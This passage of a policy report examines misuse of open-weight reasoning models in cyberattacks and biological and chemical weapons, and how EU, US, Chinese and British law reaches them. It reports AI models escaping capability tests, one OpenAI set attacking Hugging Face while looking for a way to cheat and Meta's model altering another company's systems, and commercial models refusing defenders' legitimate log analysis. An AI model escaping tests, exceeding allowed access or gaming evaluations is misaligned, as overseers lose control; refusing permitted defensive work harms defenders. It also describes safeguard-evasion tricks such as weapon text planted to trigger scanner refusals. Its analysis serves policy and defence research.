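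Some attackers also use models without an account with the developer or a machine of their own. *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense* (Markovic, 2026) describes an AI agent that takes over models left open to the internet and uses them to steal passwords and mine cryptocurrency. Any logs would belong to the owners of the hijacked models.

To separate the two explanations, researchers would need a set of attacks found without help from AI developers. Police, for example, could record every model used on the computers they seize from hackers. If closed models are as dominant there as in the published reports, criminals probably prefer them. If open models are much more common there than in the reports, the reports are missing a lot of misuse. Researchers would have to count models by task as well as by attack, since the BOSSAI operator used both open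 and closed models.

Criminal forums are a weaker source because people there talk about models they may never use. Help Net Security reports that the security company Bitsight followed 16 forums from February to August 2026 and found that mentions of open models such as GLM and DeepSeek rose sharply, particularly among skilled members. Members ranked models by how readily they comply with requests, and one reseller offered GLM for about a twentieth of the official price. Some of what such forums sell is worthless. About 200 people had paid for a "hacker AI" that Positive Technologies found to be an ordinary open model from the French company Mistral. It summarised public articles and was falsely presented as unrestricted.

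Both explanations are probably partly right. Criminals clearly value closed models, since they steal so many keys to them. But published cases come largely from companies monitoring their own customers, so the small number of open-model cases is poor evidence that such misuse is rare. RUSI wants Britain to clarify how investigators' powers apply to open models before criminals routinely use these models in serious crime.

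### Which parts of an attack get cheaper

Models save attackers the most labour on work that they can repeat and check:

- **Finding flaws.** The North Korean group APT45 sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known flaws and test exploits for them, which Google thinks would have been impractical without AI. Models can also notice mistakes in a program's logic, like the one behind the two-step login exploit. Older scanning tools mostly look for crashes and unsafe handling of data.
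- **Writing code.** The Russian group that Anthropic described had agents check whether security products recognised its malware. If they did, the agents rewrote it until they didn't. An antivirus company used to cost attackers days of work by recognising their malware, and now it may cost them very little.
- **Deception.** Attackers use models to work out who reports to whom in a company's finance department, then write convincing messages to the right person. A model can do this in the victim's own language for thousands of people.
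- **Sorting stolen data.** The Russian group used AI to extract and organise hundreds of gigabytes of it.

Other parts of an attack remain difficult. Attackers still need a way in, which is why passwords and access keys are so valuable to them. They also have to avoid alarms on a well-monitored network and decide what is worth stealing. The BOSSAI operator told the agents not to bother him with questions, and they passed over a Honduran military base because they judged it outside their task. Biasini found that novices could produce working malware that couldn't do much or be improved easily, while experts built very sophisticated tools. So far, models seem to amplify an attacker's existing skill more than they replace it. Anthropic partly disagrees, arguing that sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers.

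Cheaper attacks should affect poorly defended organisations first. An attacker who wants money has a reason to try a target when

$$p \times V > c$$

where p is the chance of success, V is what the attacker would gain and c is the cost of trying. Take a small clinic with old software and invented figures: an attack has a 10% chance of success and the data would sell for $500, so an attempt is worth $50 on average. If it takes a day of a hacker's time, at $300, the clinic is safe because nobody would bother. If a model can make the attempt for $5, the clinic becomes a target without anything about it having changed. A bank with $1 million to steal and a one-in-a-million chance of success is worth only $1 per attempt, so it still isn't worth attacking.

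Operation Snowball fits this pattern. The agent got in through a flaw in Cisco software, then exploited one flaw known since 2020 and another known since 2013. By its own account, it reached the patient records through a database that still had its default password. A cheap open model can carry out such attacks because they require repeatedly trying old methods on many machines, not discovering new ones.

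A developer can reduce a model's most advanced hacking skills without preventing much ordinary crime. Ding and Anderson report that Tencent removed some hacking abilities from its Hy4 model before releasing it, and that Alibaba withheld the weights of its newest flagship Qwen model. These steps may make new zero-days harder to find, but attackers can keep using older models against old flaws.

### Finding a flaw and installing the repair

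Amodei and the signatories of the July open letter disagree about whether broad access to good models helps defenders more than attackers. Attackers and defenders can use the same model to find the same flaw, but defenders then have more work to do. An attacker needs one working exploit, while the software's maker has to confirm the flaw, write a repair and check that it doesn't break anything else. Every customer then has to install the repair, and a hospital may first need to test it on equipment that has to keep running.

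Publishing a fix also helps attackers, who can compare the old and new versions of the program to work out what was wrong. Models are good at this, as GLM-5.3's attacks on Firefox showed. People call attacks of this kind n-day attacks, because the flaw has been public for some number of days.

Defenders can now have very little time to install a patch. When the makers of Gitea, a program for storing and sharing code, released a patch for a critical flaw, a working exploit was public the next day. Help Net Security's *Over 575 malicious OpenClaw skills delivered malware to Windows and macOS* (2026) reports that attackers adapted the exploit, broke into Gitea servers and stole code and passwords. Fixing flaws can take far longer. The oldest flaw in Operation Snowball was 13 years old, and most of the flaws Mythos Preview found had still not been fixed in September. These are extreme cases,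 so they don't show how long attackers or defenders typically take.

If attackers have an exploit X days after a repair comes out, and a company installs the repair after I days, the company is exposed for

$$E = I - X$$

days, provided that I is larger. Suppose a company takes 30 days. If attackers need 25 days, it is exposed for five. If they need one day, it is exposed for 29. But if a better model then cuts the attackers' time from a day to an hour, the company's exposure grows by less than a day. Where exploits already appear the day after a patch, faster models can't make this particular problem much worse, and only faster installation will make it better.

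More capable models could still do harm by finding more flaws, because a company that can test and install ten updates a month won't cope well with 100. Attackers are also moving faster once they are inside a system. Anthropic describes one intruder who went from a single stolen access token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes a criminal whose AI agents compromised thousands of passwords and other credentials in that time. A security team that reads its alerts the next morning would have been too late to stop either attack.

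Defenders have advantages too. A developer can search its code and fix flaws before release, when no attacker has seen the program and no customer has to install an update. Google has one AI agent that looks for unknown flaws and another that writes repairs. The first helped to find a flaw that attackers were about to use, and Google was able to stop them. A program also has a limited number of flaws, so if its makers repair them faster than they add new ones, attackers will eventually find fewer. In the long run, this should favour defenders of well-maintained software, such as browsers and phones, but it won't help a clinic whose equipment no longer receives updates.

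In the next few years, cheap models will probably help attackers more than defenders where security flaws are fixed slowly, and help defenders more where one company controls the software and can update it automatically.

### How Hugging Face investigated its break-in

The best-known example of an open model helping defenders is the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the intruder uploaded a malicious dataset that made one of the company's machines run hostile code. From there, the intruder collected passwords and spread through several internal systems over a weekend. The company's AI-assisted monitoring detected the break-in.

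The investigators then had to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions, some of them decoys. They wanted a model to read the log, reconstruct the order of events and list the stolen credentials. They first tried commercial models, but the safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands and they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Fortune (2026) identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which refused "a large part of that work". Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2 on its own machines and finished the analysis in hours rather than the days it says such work would normally take. Running the model locally also meant that the stolen credentials in the log didn't have to leave the company.

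Hugging Face hosts open models, so it has an interest in telling this story. But OpenAI, which sells mostly closed models, confirmed that the investigation was already under way with open models when OpenAI made contact. OpenAI knew about the attack because its own models had carried it out. They had escaped from a test of their hacking ability, for which OpenAI had deliberately relaxed their safeguards, and were looking for a way to cheat. Because the attacking models were closed, the attack is not evidence of what criminals do with open ones.

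The episode does show that refusals can hurt defenders, and that a model doesn't have to be the best to help them. GLM-5.2 was well behind the closed models at breaking into networks, but reading logs is easier than writing exploits. Criminals have also started to take advantage of refusals. One group pasted descriptions of biological and nuclear weapons into its malware so that AI security scanners would refuse to examine the code, according to Calcalist's *Cybercriminals are turning AI’s safety guardrails against it*.

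Anthropic or OpenAI could have given Hugging Face's investigators a less restricted version of a closed model, as Anthropic does for members of Project Glasswing, so the incident doesn't show that everyone needs the weights. That access would have dealt with the refusals, but the investigators would still have had to send stolen credentials to another company. It would also have had to be arranged before the attack, because applying during one would delay the investigation. Hugging Face says the incident is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. It advises other companies to choose a capable model that they can run themselves, and to test it before they need it. A large company can do this fairly easily, but the clinic would probably have to rely on a security firm.

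## What open reasoning models change for biological and chemical weapons

A reasoning model can write a software exploit and test it on the same computer, but a person has to do the laboratory work for a biological or chemical weapon, with equipment and materials that may be hard to get. Most of the disagreement about these models is over how much good advice helps that person.

### The stages of an attack

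Getting information out of a model is "one small step" on a long path to an attack, Steph Guerra told RAND. A model could matter at several stages of that path:

| Stage | How a reasoning model could matter | What remains difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | It might encourage someone, or make a plan look achievable | Very few people want to do this |
| Information | It can find, explain and combine published research | A beginner may not recognise a wrong answer |
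| Materials | It might help someone get round controls on sales | Suppliers can check customers and refuse orders |
| Laboratory work | It can suggest why an experiment failed | Someone still has to do the experiment |
| Release | It might help with planning | The weapon has to work outside a laboratory |

In RAND's podcast *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026), Guerra also worries about biological agents that don't exist in nature. Specialised models that produce genetic sequences instead of text matter more for creating these, but reasoning models could make the specialised models easier to use. In *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (2026), Lee, Worland and colleagues tested seven AI agents and found they could carry out the first steps of using such tools. They recommend testing next whether AI agents can design anything with them.

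For someone who already intends an attack, the chance of success is roughly the product of the chances at the other four stages:

$$P = p_{\text{information}} \times p_{\text{materials}} \times p_{\text{laboratory}} \times p_{\text{release}}$$

If an attempt has four stages, with invented chances of success of 50%, 20%, 5% and 40%, it succeeds 0.2% of the time. If a model raises the first chance to 100% and doubles the third, the overall chance rises fourfold, to 0.8%. If better controls then cut the chance of getting the materials, the second stage, from 20% to 2%, the overall chance falls to 0.08%, which is lower than before the model existed. In reality the stages aren't independent, since someone skilled enough to pass one is more likely to pass the next. A model could also increase the number of people who try.

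### The trial of 153 novices

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested the laboratory stage directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with almost no laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory in Massachusetts. They randomly assigned 77 to use language models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, helped fund the trial but had no authority over its design.

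Participants worked alone, using a harmless virus, on five tasks that together imitate making a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody gave them instructions or told them which materials to choose. The staff who assessed their samples didn't know which group each came from.

The main outcome was completing the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with models (5.2%) and five without them (6.6%) did so. On this measure the models gave no detectable help, but so few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. The team had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. At the actual rates, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success.

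Other results suggest a modest benefit. In the group with models, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% in the other group, and they did so about six days sooner. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked, a larger share of the group with models reached the step. In an analysis devised after the trial, the team pooled all the tasks and estimated that models made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so the results are also consistent with models reducing success. The same analysis put the gain for the three core tasks together at only 1.3 times, with a similarly wide interval, even though small gains at each task might be expected to multiply over a sequence.

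A trial needs many more people to settle the question when success is this rare. The usual formula for the number in each group is

$$n = \frac{(1.645+1.282)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates, and the constants are set for a 90% chance of detecting a real benefit and a 5% chance of a false alarm. To detect a doubling from 6.6% to 13.2%, each group would need about 350 people, more than four times as many as in this trial.

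Whether a 1.4-fold benefit is reassuring depends on the size of the harm. RAND's strategy against biological attacks deals with events at least ten times as bad as Covid-19, which caused about 7 million confirmed deaths. If the yearly chance of such an attack were one in 10,000, an invented figure, the expected toll would be 7,000 deaths a year. A 1.4-fold increase in that chance would add 2,800, and an increase at the top of the trial's interval would add about 11,000. But success at one laboratory task is only part of a real attack, so the overall chance might rise by a quite different amount.

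### What is known about newer and open models

The trial used only closed models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Most dated from the first half of 2025, and GPT-5 became available only about two weeks before the trial ended. The developers' safety classifiers, or filters, were off, so the trial is a reasonable guide to open models of similar ability. If open models lag by about half a year, people could download comparable models by early 2026. The best open models are now much more capable than those in the trial.

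Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst case. Specialised biology models released since then make fewer errors, and people are getting better at using models. The trial also left out buying materials and setting up a laboratory, so it can't show how much a model would help with those.

*Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*, OpenAI's study of gpt-oss, dates from August 2025, and its reassuring comparisons with o3 and with other open models of the time are now out of date. According to The Next Web, the nonprofit SaferAI puts GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on hacking and biology tasks. Better open models make gpt-oss less of a concern than when it came out, but OpenAI's result can't be applied to them. Their developers would have to repeat the study, and Paskov and colleagues found that few have done anything like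 it.

RAND has evaluated open-weight models more recently. Guerra told RAND that her team had tested "a few different" ones and found their abilities "quite comparable" to those of frontier models, which could mean level with the frontier or several months behind it. She also said it is very hard to test the risk of an attack from beginning to end, so researchers rely on "snapshots" of particular abilities. Her team's finding therefore doesn't show that a novice with an open model would get any further in a laboratory than the novices in the trial did. In August 2026 she said that most dangerous thresholds in biology had not yet been crossed, according to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026).

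In its September 2026 report, Anthropic says that its closed models from 2025 clearly could not give a skilled person meaningful help with dangerous research, but that it can no longer promise this of today's models. It has therefore restricted a wide range of biology questions on Claude Fable 5. Raschka estimates that Kimi K3.1 Pro, which anyone can download, has since matched the slightly newer Fable 5.1 on a general index. It could still be weaker at biology, which the index doesn't specifically test. Kimi K3, for example, was much weaker at writing exploits than its general scores suggested. Filtering biology out of the training data could also limit a model's ability in the subject. But if Kimi K3.1 Pro is as good at biology as at other subjects, people can now freely get much of the help that Anthropic restricts.

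Open models' refusals offer limited protection even before anyone removes them. *BioTIER* (2026) tested how models respond to dangerous biology questions, and none of the open models it tested refused more than 47.1% of them.

### Scientists who hid their use of Claude

Anthropic's report also describes five cases in which people used its models "in ways that could support biological weapons development" (Combs, 2026, *AI has been misused for biological weapons research, surveillance and cyber attacks*). They were working scientists, several of them in state-supported programmes. Anthropic withheld their names and countries and does not claim that they intended harm.

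Its safeguards worked differently in each case:

- **Blocked.** A classifier stopped a request for help with a grant application. The research would have given a virus new or stronger properties, and a military institute was going to carry it out.
- **Pushed to weaker models.** Another researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about a dangerous animal virus. The safeguards confined the work to Anthropic's weakest models, which gave mostly clerical help.
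- **Allowed.** A third user had Claude Opus 5 draft an entire grant application in about an hour. The safeguards let it through because the stated aim was to weaken a virus.
- **Outside the classifier's scope.** Two researchers redesigned toxins, mostly with stated medical aims. The classifier is meant to keep novices away from known weapons that could cause a catastrophe, so it barely interfered.

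The users in these cases differ from those in the trial. A professional virologist already has a laboratory and the skill to use it, so a model mainly saves time on reading, planning and writing.

The cases are weak evidence of an actual weapons programme. Any scientist in a country where Anthropic doesn't sell Claude has to get round its controls to use it, so hiding their location doesn't show that they intend harm. Over 30 days, Anthropic found about 35 research efforts linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions, and most were ordinary civilian science. It presents the cases as evidence of serious dual-use research by states of concern, not of an imminent threat. It favours offering advanced biology capabilities only to verified users, on services that keep records, which would suit a company that sells closed models.

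Intent is hard to judge even with full access to a user's conversations with a model. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme. It employed thousands of researchers, most of whom thought they were doing basic or defensive work. A model's developer could read every message from such a researcher without finding any sign of malice.

### Why this kind of detection needs a closed service

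In the first case, the blocked request led Anthropic's staff to investigate who had sent it. They found a platform that served dozens of life scientists and disguised where its customers were. They needed the text of the request, account details and traces linking the accounts to discover this. Anthropic then banned the accounts and warned other AI companies and governments.

Someone who runs an open model on their own machine gives the developer none of this information. CBS News notes that Anthropic's disclosure was possible partly because Claude is a closed service. Even the developer of a closed service can be unable to see what users do, since the platform had deliberately used a form of access under which Anthropic doesn't keep conversations.

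Detection also didn't stop the platform for long. Its operator returned within days of the ban and later set the service to send biology questions to another, more permissive model. Anthropic doesn't specify whether that model was open. But in a separate case involving conventional weapons, it found a user running a self-hosted model alongside Claude. Users who lose access to Claude could move all their work to a self-hosted model.

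### Whether hands-on skill still protects

Tacit knowledge is skill that people pick up by practising or watching others, such as noticing that a dish of cells looks unhealthy. If people can't put it into words, no model can pass it on, and a novice with perfect written instructions will still fail.

Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that safety assessments rely too heavily on the need for practical skill as a barrier. They mainly cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make an explosive, along with past efforts to write down the steps for producing viruses. The Norwegian case shows that a determined person can sometimes acquire difficult practical skills. It doesn't show how often this happens, because the attempts of amateurs who give up are rarely documented. Making an explosive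 also takes different skills from keeping living cells healthy.

The novice trial offers support to both sides. Growing cells was the task experts expected to depend on tacit knowledge, yet 55% of the people without models managed it. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, so videos seem to have replaced a teacher for at least one delicate skill. But about 94% of participants failed to complete the core tasks, even though they were given a laboratory and materials.

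Some of those failures came from the models' errors rather than a lack of manual skill. On the DNA task, models often gave people wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Better models could avoid such errors even if users' manual skills didn't improve. The low completion rate is therefore weaker evidence for the tacit-knowledge barrier than it appears.

A third group in such a trial, with a human expert available by video call, would help settle the dispute. If most of that group still failed, hands-on skill would be a barrier however good the models became. If most succeeded, good instruction would be enough to overcome that barrier, which would last only until a model could teach as well as the expert. Neither result would apply much to the scientists in Anthropic's report, who already have the skill.

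### Controls on materials and the speed of defence

In his post for Anthropic, Amodei treats his worry that attacks will outpace defences in biology as a question that still needs testing. His scenario assumes that the attacker can use "widely available materials".

Supporters of controls on materials would challenge that assumption. The strategy from RAND (2026), which isn't a reply to Amodei, relies on such controls mainly against lone individuals.

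The two views conflict mainly over the factual question of whether someone can obtain everything needed for a serious attack without going through a supplier who screens customers. If so, screening won't help much, and the information a model can provide matters more. Otherwise, controls on materials may outweigh even a large improvement in models, as in the worked example above. These controls would also avoid the delay that worries Amodei, because a supplier can refuse an order before an outbreak begins.

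These controls have their own weaknesses. RAND warns that some of the safeguards in its strategy will take years to build, and that several work less well if the United States acts alone. Models might also help people evade the controls, so the materials stage isn't completely separate from the information stage. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, judges that the need for laboratories, equipment, trained staff and suppliers is still an obstacle to misuse but a weakening one, partly because of unscreened suppliers and open models.

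### Chemical weapons

There is less public evidence on chemical weapons. La Nouvelle Tribune's *IA : des terroristes pourraient développer des armes chimiques et biologiques* (2026) summarises a study by Crimson Flare of open models with their safeguards removed. The study concludes that such models, running offline, could make some steps towards chemical or biological weapons easier. It does not establish that an inexperienced person could make a working weapon with a model alone. In March 2026, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which oversees the treaty banning them, also judged that AI could speed up chemical research and create new security problems. Both are judgements about what could happen, whereas Hong and colleagues measured how much better people perform with a model in biology.

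The biology results don't transfer easily to chemical weapons. Chemical work differs from the tasks in the trial because it doesn't involve keeping cells alive, so a novice might find it easier or harder. A chemical agent doesn't spread from person to person, so the harm depends on how much someone can make and deliver. This limits the scale of an attack and gives chemical suppliers more chance to notice unusual orders.

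### Predictions about a first attack

*A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published by the Belfer Center in October 2026, examines how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments might contribute to a major cyber, biological or chemical attack. In it, Casper and three co-authors outline two hypothetical scenarios and make nine falsifiable predictions about how the first such attack may happen.

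Publishing predictions in advance makes it harder for people to claim after an attack that it proved what they had always believed. But these predictions are about how a first attack would happen, so nobody can check them until there is one. Several years without an attack wouldn't show that the predictions were wrong, and a single attack would test them on only one case. Investigators would also have to work out which model, if any, the attackers had used.

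## Which laws reach a model whose weights are public

Suppose a Chinese company with no European office trains a reasoning model the size of DeepSeek-V3 and publishes the weights on Hugging Face in December 2026. A cloud company runs the model for paying customers. A hobbyist trains away its refusals and posts the altered copy, and someone uses that copy to break into a clinic's computers. Most AI law places its duties on the developer, and criminal law applies to whoever attacked the clinic. Hugging Face, the cloud company and the hobbyist have much lighter legal duties.

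### What the developer owes in the European Union

The EU's AI Act has the most detailed rules for developers who publish their models' weights. The rules cover "general-purpose" models. The European Commission counts a model as general-purpose if it can generate language and took more than 10²³ operations to train. DeepSeek-V3 took about 33 times that many.

The EU's AI Act still applies when a developer gives its model away. According to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a developer places a model on the market when it first supplies the model in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays. De Gregorio concludes in *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) that publishing a model on Hugging Face counts as placing it on the market, since Europeans can download it there.

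The duties have applied since August 2025. They depend on whether the model is open-source and whether it has "systemic risk", the Act's term for dangers that come with the most capable models. Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024) lists them, and BDO's *Navigating the AI Act* adds that the open-source exemption extends to the article on representatives:

| Duty | Closed model | Open-source model | Any model with systemic risk |
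|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for regulators | Yes | No | Yes |
| Give information to companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Have a policy for obeying EU copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Appoint a representative in the EU, if based elsewhere | Yes | No | Yes |
| Test the model adversarially, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure | No | No | Yes |

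Only the last row deals directly with misuse. The developer of an ordinary open-source model must provide a copyright policy and a data summary, and neither would show whether the model can write exploits.

To get the exemption, a developer has to use a licence that lets people access, use, modify and distribute the model, and has to publish the weights and information on the model's architecture and use (text of the Act, artificialintelligenceact.eu). De Gregorio, writing before the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) came out, worried that hardly any open-weight model would qualify if "open-source" were read strictly to require public training data, and that some risky models might escape scrutiny if it were read loosely. But the exemption doesn't require developers to publish training data, so the licence is probably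 the bigger obstacle. The MIT licence that DeepSeek used for R1 should qualify. Kimi K3.1 Pro's licence probably doesn't, because it makes larger sellers sign a separate agreement.

A developer can show that it complies by following a voluntary code of practice. Özcan and colleagues point out that the code encourages safeguards and clear documentation before release because an open model is hard to monitor afterward.

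### Enforcing the Act against a company abroad

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluation of a model, and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Developers of models on the market before August 2025, including R1, have until August 2027 to comply.

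An order to withdraw a closed model would end access to it in Europe, but the same order wouldn't affect existing copies of an open one.

A foreign developer might simply ignore the law. A representative would give the Commission someone in the EU to deal with, but the exemption covers that requirement too, so the Chinese company in the example doesn't need to appoint one unless its model has systemic risk. If the company ignored a fine, the Commission would have to look for assets or customers in Europe. A company that only publishes files, rather than selling a hosted service there, may have no European business to lose.

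artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* explains that if the original developer has explicitly excluded use in the EU, a company that builds the model into a product for the European market becomes the provider and takes on the duties. Someone is then responsible for the product, but a foreign developer can easily avoid the duties by adding a line to its licence, which won't stop Europeans from downloading the model. Özcan and colleagues mention a similar failure, in which Chinese researchers allegedly used Meta's models for military purposes that the licence prohibited.

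### Working out whether a model crosses the line

The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations. The usual estimate for a language model is

$$\text{training computation} \approx 6 \times \text{active parameters} \times \text{training tokens}$$

The 6 is the number of operations per parameter for each token. Processing the token takes two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameter takes roughly four more. For DeepSeek-V3, the base of R1, this gives

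$$6 \times (3.7 \times 10^{10}) \times (1.48 \times 10^{13}) \approx 3.3 \times 10^{24}$$

This is a third of the threshold. A model of that size would need about 45 trillion training tokens to reach it. The reasoning stage that turned V3 into R1 would add only a few percent, so the step that made R1 worth regulating barely changes the Act's measure.

By Epoch AI's estimates, Kimi K2.5 is below the line as well, while GPT-4, a much weaker model, is above it.

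A developer whose model is above the threshold can contest the presumption that it poses systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold because of its abilities or reach. The Commission could therefore have designated a model like R1, but it would have had to notice the model and make a case, probably after the weights were public.

### Why training computation is a weak measure

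The Act's threshold of 10²⁵ operations dates from 2024 and stays fixed unless the Commission amends it. If the computation needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, a model that would have taken 10²⁵ operations to train in 2024 takes about 1.1 × 10²⁴ two years later. The Commission would then have to lower the threshold every year to keep covering models with the same capability.

Distillation makes training computation a less reliable measure of a model's ability. Training a 32-billion-parameter model on 800,000 solutions from a stronger one, each 10,000 tokens long, takes about 1.5 × 10²¹ operations, less than a six-thousandth of the threshold. The small model's earlier training also counts towards its total, but most of the computation behind its new ability went into training the stronger model. Regulators could try to count that too, but a developer that distilled a rival's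 closed model wouldn't know the figure and would be reluctant to admit to the distillation.

Users can also make a model more capable after training by having it use more computation for each answer. With enough computation per answer, a small Llama model beat one more than 20 times its size. Someone who has a model write 100 exploits and keeps the one that works uses a hundred times as much computation as someone who asks once, but the amount of computation used in training is the same for both.

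De Gregorio wants regulators to keep thresholds as a rough guide but adjust them based on what tests show a model can do. He would also aim the strictest controls at particular abilities, such as reliably writing exploits for critical flaws, instead of at whole models. In *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026), the law firm Mishcon de Reya similarly favours rules based on capability and risk over rules based on openness alone.

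Capability is more closely tied to risk than training computation is, but it is much harder to measure. A developer can estimate a model's training computation before the run begins and so know which rules will apply. It can test the model's capability only after paying to train it. The result also depends on how hard the testers try, so a developer that wants to avoid regulation has a reason to make less effort.

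The two measures might work best in sequence, with a low computing threshold that triggers a test and a test result that determines the developer's duties. A threshold of 10²⁴ operations would cover models like V3. At 40% of peak speed, 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips could reach it in about 39 days, at a cost of around $3.5 million if each chip-hour costs $5. A developer that spends this much on one run could probably afford a modest test. A distilled model could still fall below the threshold, so regulators would also need the power to test any model that outsiders report as unusually capable.

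### What the developer owes in the United States

American federal law doesn't require anyone to test a model before releasing it. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an order that set up a voluntary system. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) describes classified benchmarks that the National Security Agency administers, and Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* explains how developers are meant to take part:

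1. The developer asks the government whether its model is good enough at cyber operations to be a "covered frontier model".
2. If it is, the developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to trusted partners.
3. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

The order expressly doesn't authorise compulsory licensing or approval. Its threshold concerns cyber capabilities, so a model dangerous only in biology might not meet it.

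Open models are outside even this voluntary system. The Standard's *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release* attributes the exemption to the wish to compete with China. It also quotes Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank founded by a former Google chief executive, complaining that the country still has no predictable process set in law. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) also reported the exemption in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, but on the same day Mitchell (2026) wrote in *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* that officials had told companies they were considering ending it. The administration had finalised the framework by then but still hadn't published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

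The exemption may also have drawbacks for open developers. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that some of them don't know whether they could submit a model voluntarily. Some people also worry that customers will prefer closed models that appear to have government approval.

In Tech Policy Press, Mark MacCarthy of Georgetown University cites Meta as an example of how odd the exemption is. Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 escaped from a cybersecurity test and altered another company's systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of the next version, 1.2, which would exempt it from the review even though Meta would have less control over it.

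In September, Meta and five other American companies signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors, according to the Associated Press.

### The American state laws

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, sets binding rules for developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting later fine-tuning. They must tell the state about serious safety incidents and publish a report when they release the model. Publishing the weights counts as a release. Developers that, together with their affiliates, have more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. The law requires disclosure, but a developer that discloses a serious risk can still publish the model.

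New York and Illinois have also passed laws with revenue and computing tests. New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027.

Training DeepSeek-V3 took about a thirtieth of the computation set by California's threshold, and Kimi K2.5 took about a seventeenth. Even a developer that exceeds the threshold avoids the heavier duties if its revenue is low, which is more likely if it gives its best product away. Amazon, which publishes Ergo, has revenue far above the cutoff, so its duties depend on how much computation it used. The revenue test protects start-ups from paperwork they can't afford, but it is a poor guide to danger because a stolen password harms the victim just as much whatever the developer's revenue.

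These laws may not last. Lathrop GPM's *New Executive Order Signals Evolving Federal Approach to AI* connects the June order to one from December 2025 on overriding state AI laws, and Pillsbury describes a bipartisan draft bill that would temporarily suspend some of them. Software companies are also lobbying Congress. *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* (Dille, 2026) reports that the Business Software Alliance argued for this access on 2 December, citing lower costs across many industries. Some of its members save money when models are cheap.

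### What the developer owes in China and Britain

China's main rules on generative AI, the Interim Measures of 2023, apply to both open and closed models. According to Özcan and colleagues, the rules deal mostly with content, intellectual property and users' rights, and much less with testing for dangerous abilities. A company that offers a chatbot to the Chinese public must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm if the service could influence public opinion.

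These duties apply to services for people in mainland China. The measures exempt organisations that develop the technology without offering it to the public there, so publishing weights for foreigners to download doesn't seem to trigger them. DeepSeek has to register its own chatbot in China, but registration mainly concerns the chatbot's answers to Chinese users, and a foreigner who downloads the weights can change how the model answers. The export controls that Beijing proposed in October would come closer to regulating foreign downloads.

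In January 2026, a British MP asked what the government could do to delay or prohibit the release of a model that AISI thought could seriously help people develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The responsible minister replied in *Artificial Intelligence* (Narayan, 2026) that AI should be regulated "at the point of use". He mentioned a law that can keep risky suppliers out of public contracts and others that protect against chemical and biological incidents, but he mentioned no power to stop a release. AISI can test a model and warn its developer, but it depends on the developer to act.

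### The hosting site and the company that runs the model

A Chinese developer that uploads its model to Hugging Face remains the model's provider under the EU AI Act, as Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27* explains. Hugging Face doesn't take over the duty to test the model or document its training. This makes sense for a site that hosts mostly harmless models, since its staff can't know how other people trained them.

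Companies that run open models for others include Amazon, Microsoft and specialists like Together AI and Fireworks, according to the Manhattan Institute. They know more about their users than a model library does, because they have customers' payment details and can see at least how much computing each customer uses. But a company that runs somebody else's unmodified model doesn't clearly become its provider either. If it builds the model into its own product, separate rules on AI systems may apply.

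General internet law might reach the sites that host model weights. The EU's Digital Services Act requires them to deal with notices of illegal content. But the AI Act doesn't ban models whose refusals have been removed, so it is unclear whether removing them could make a file of weights illegal content. A site that wants to keep such a file up could reasonably reply to a notice that the file breaks no law.

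### The person who modifies the model

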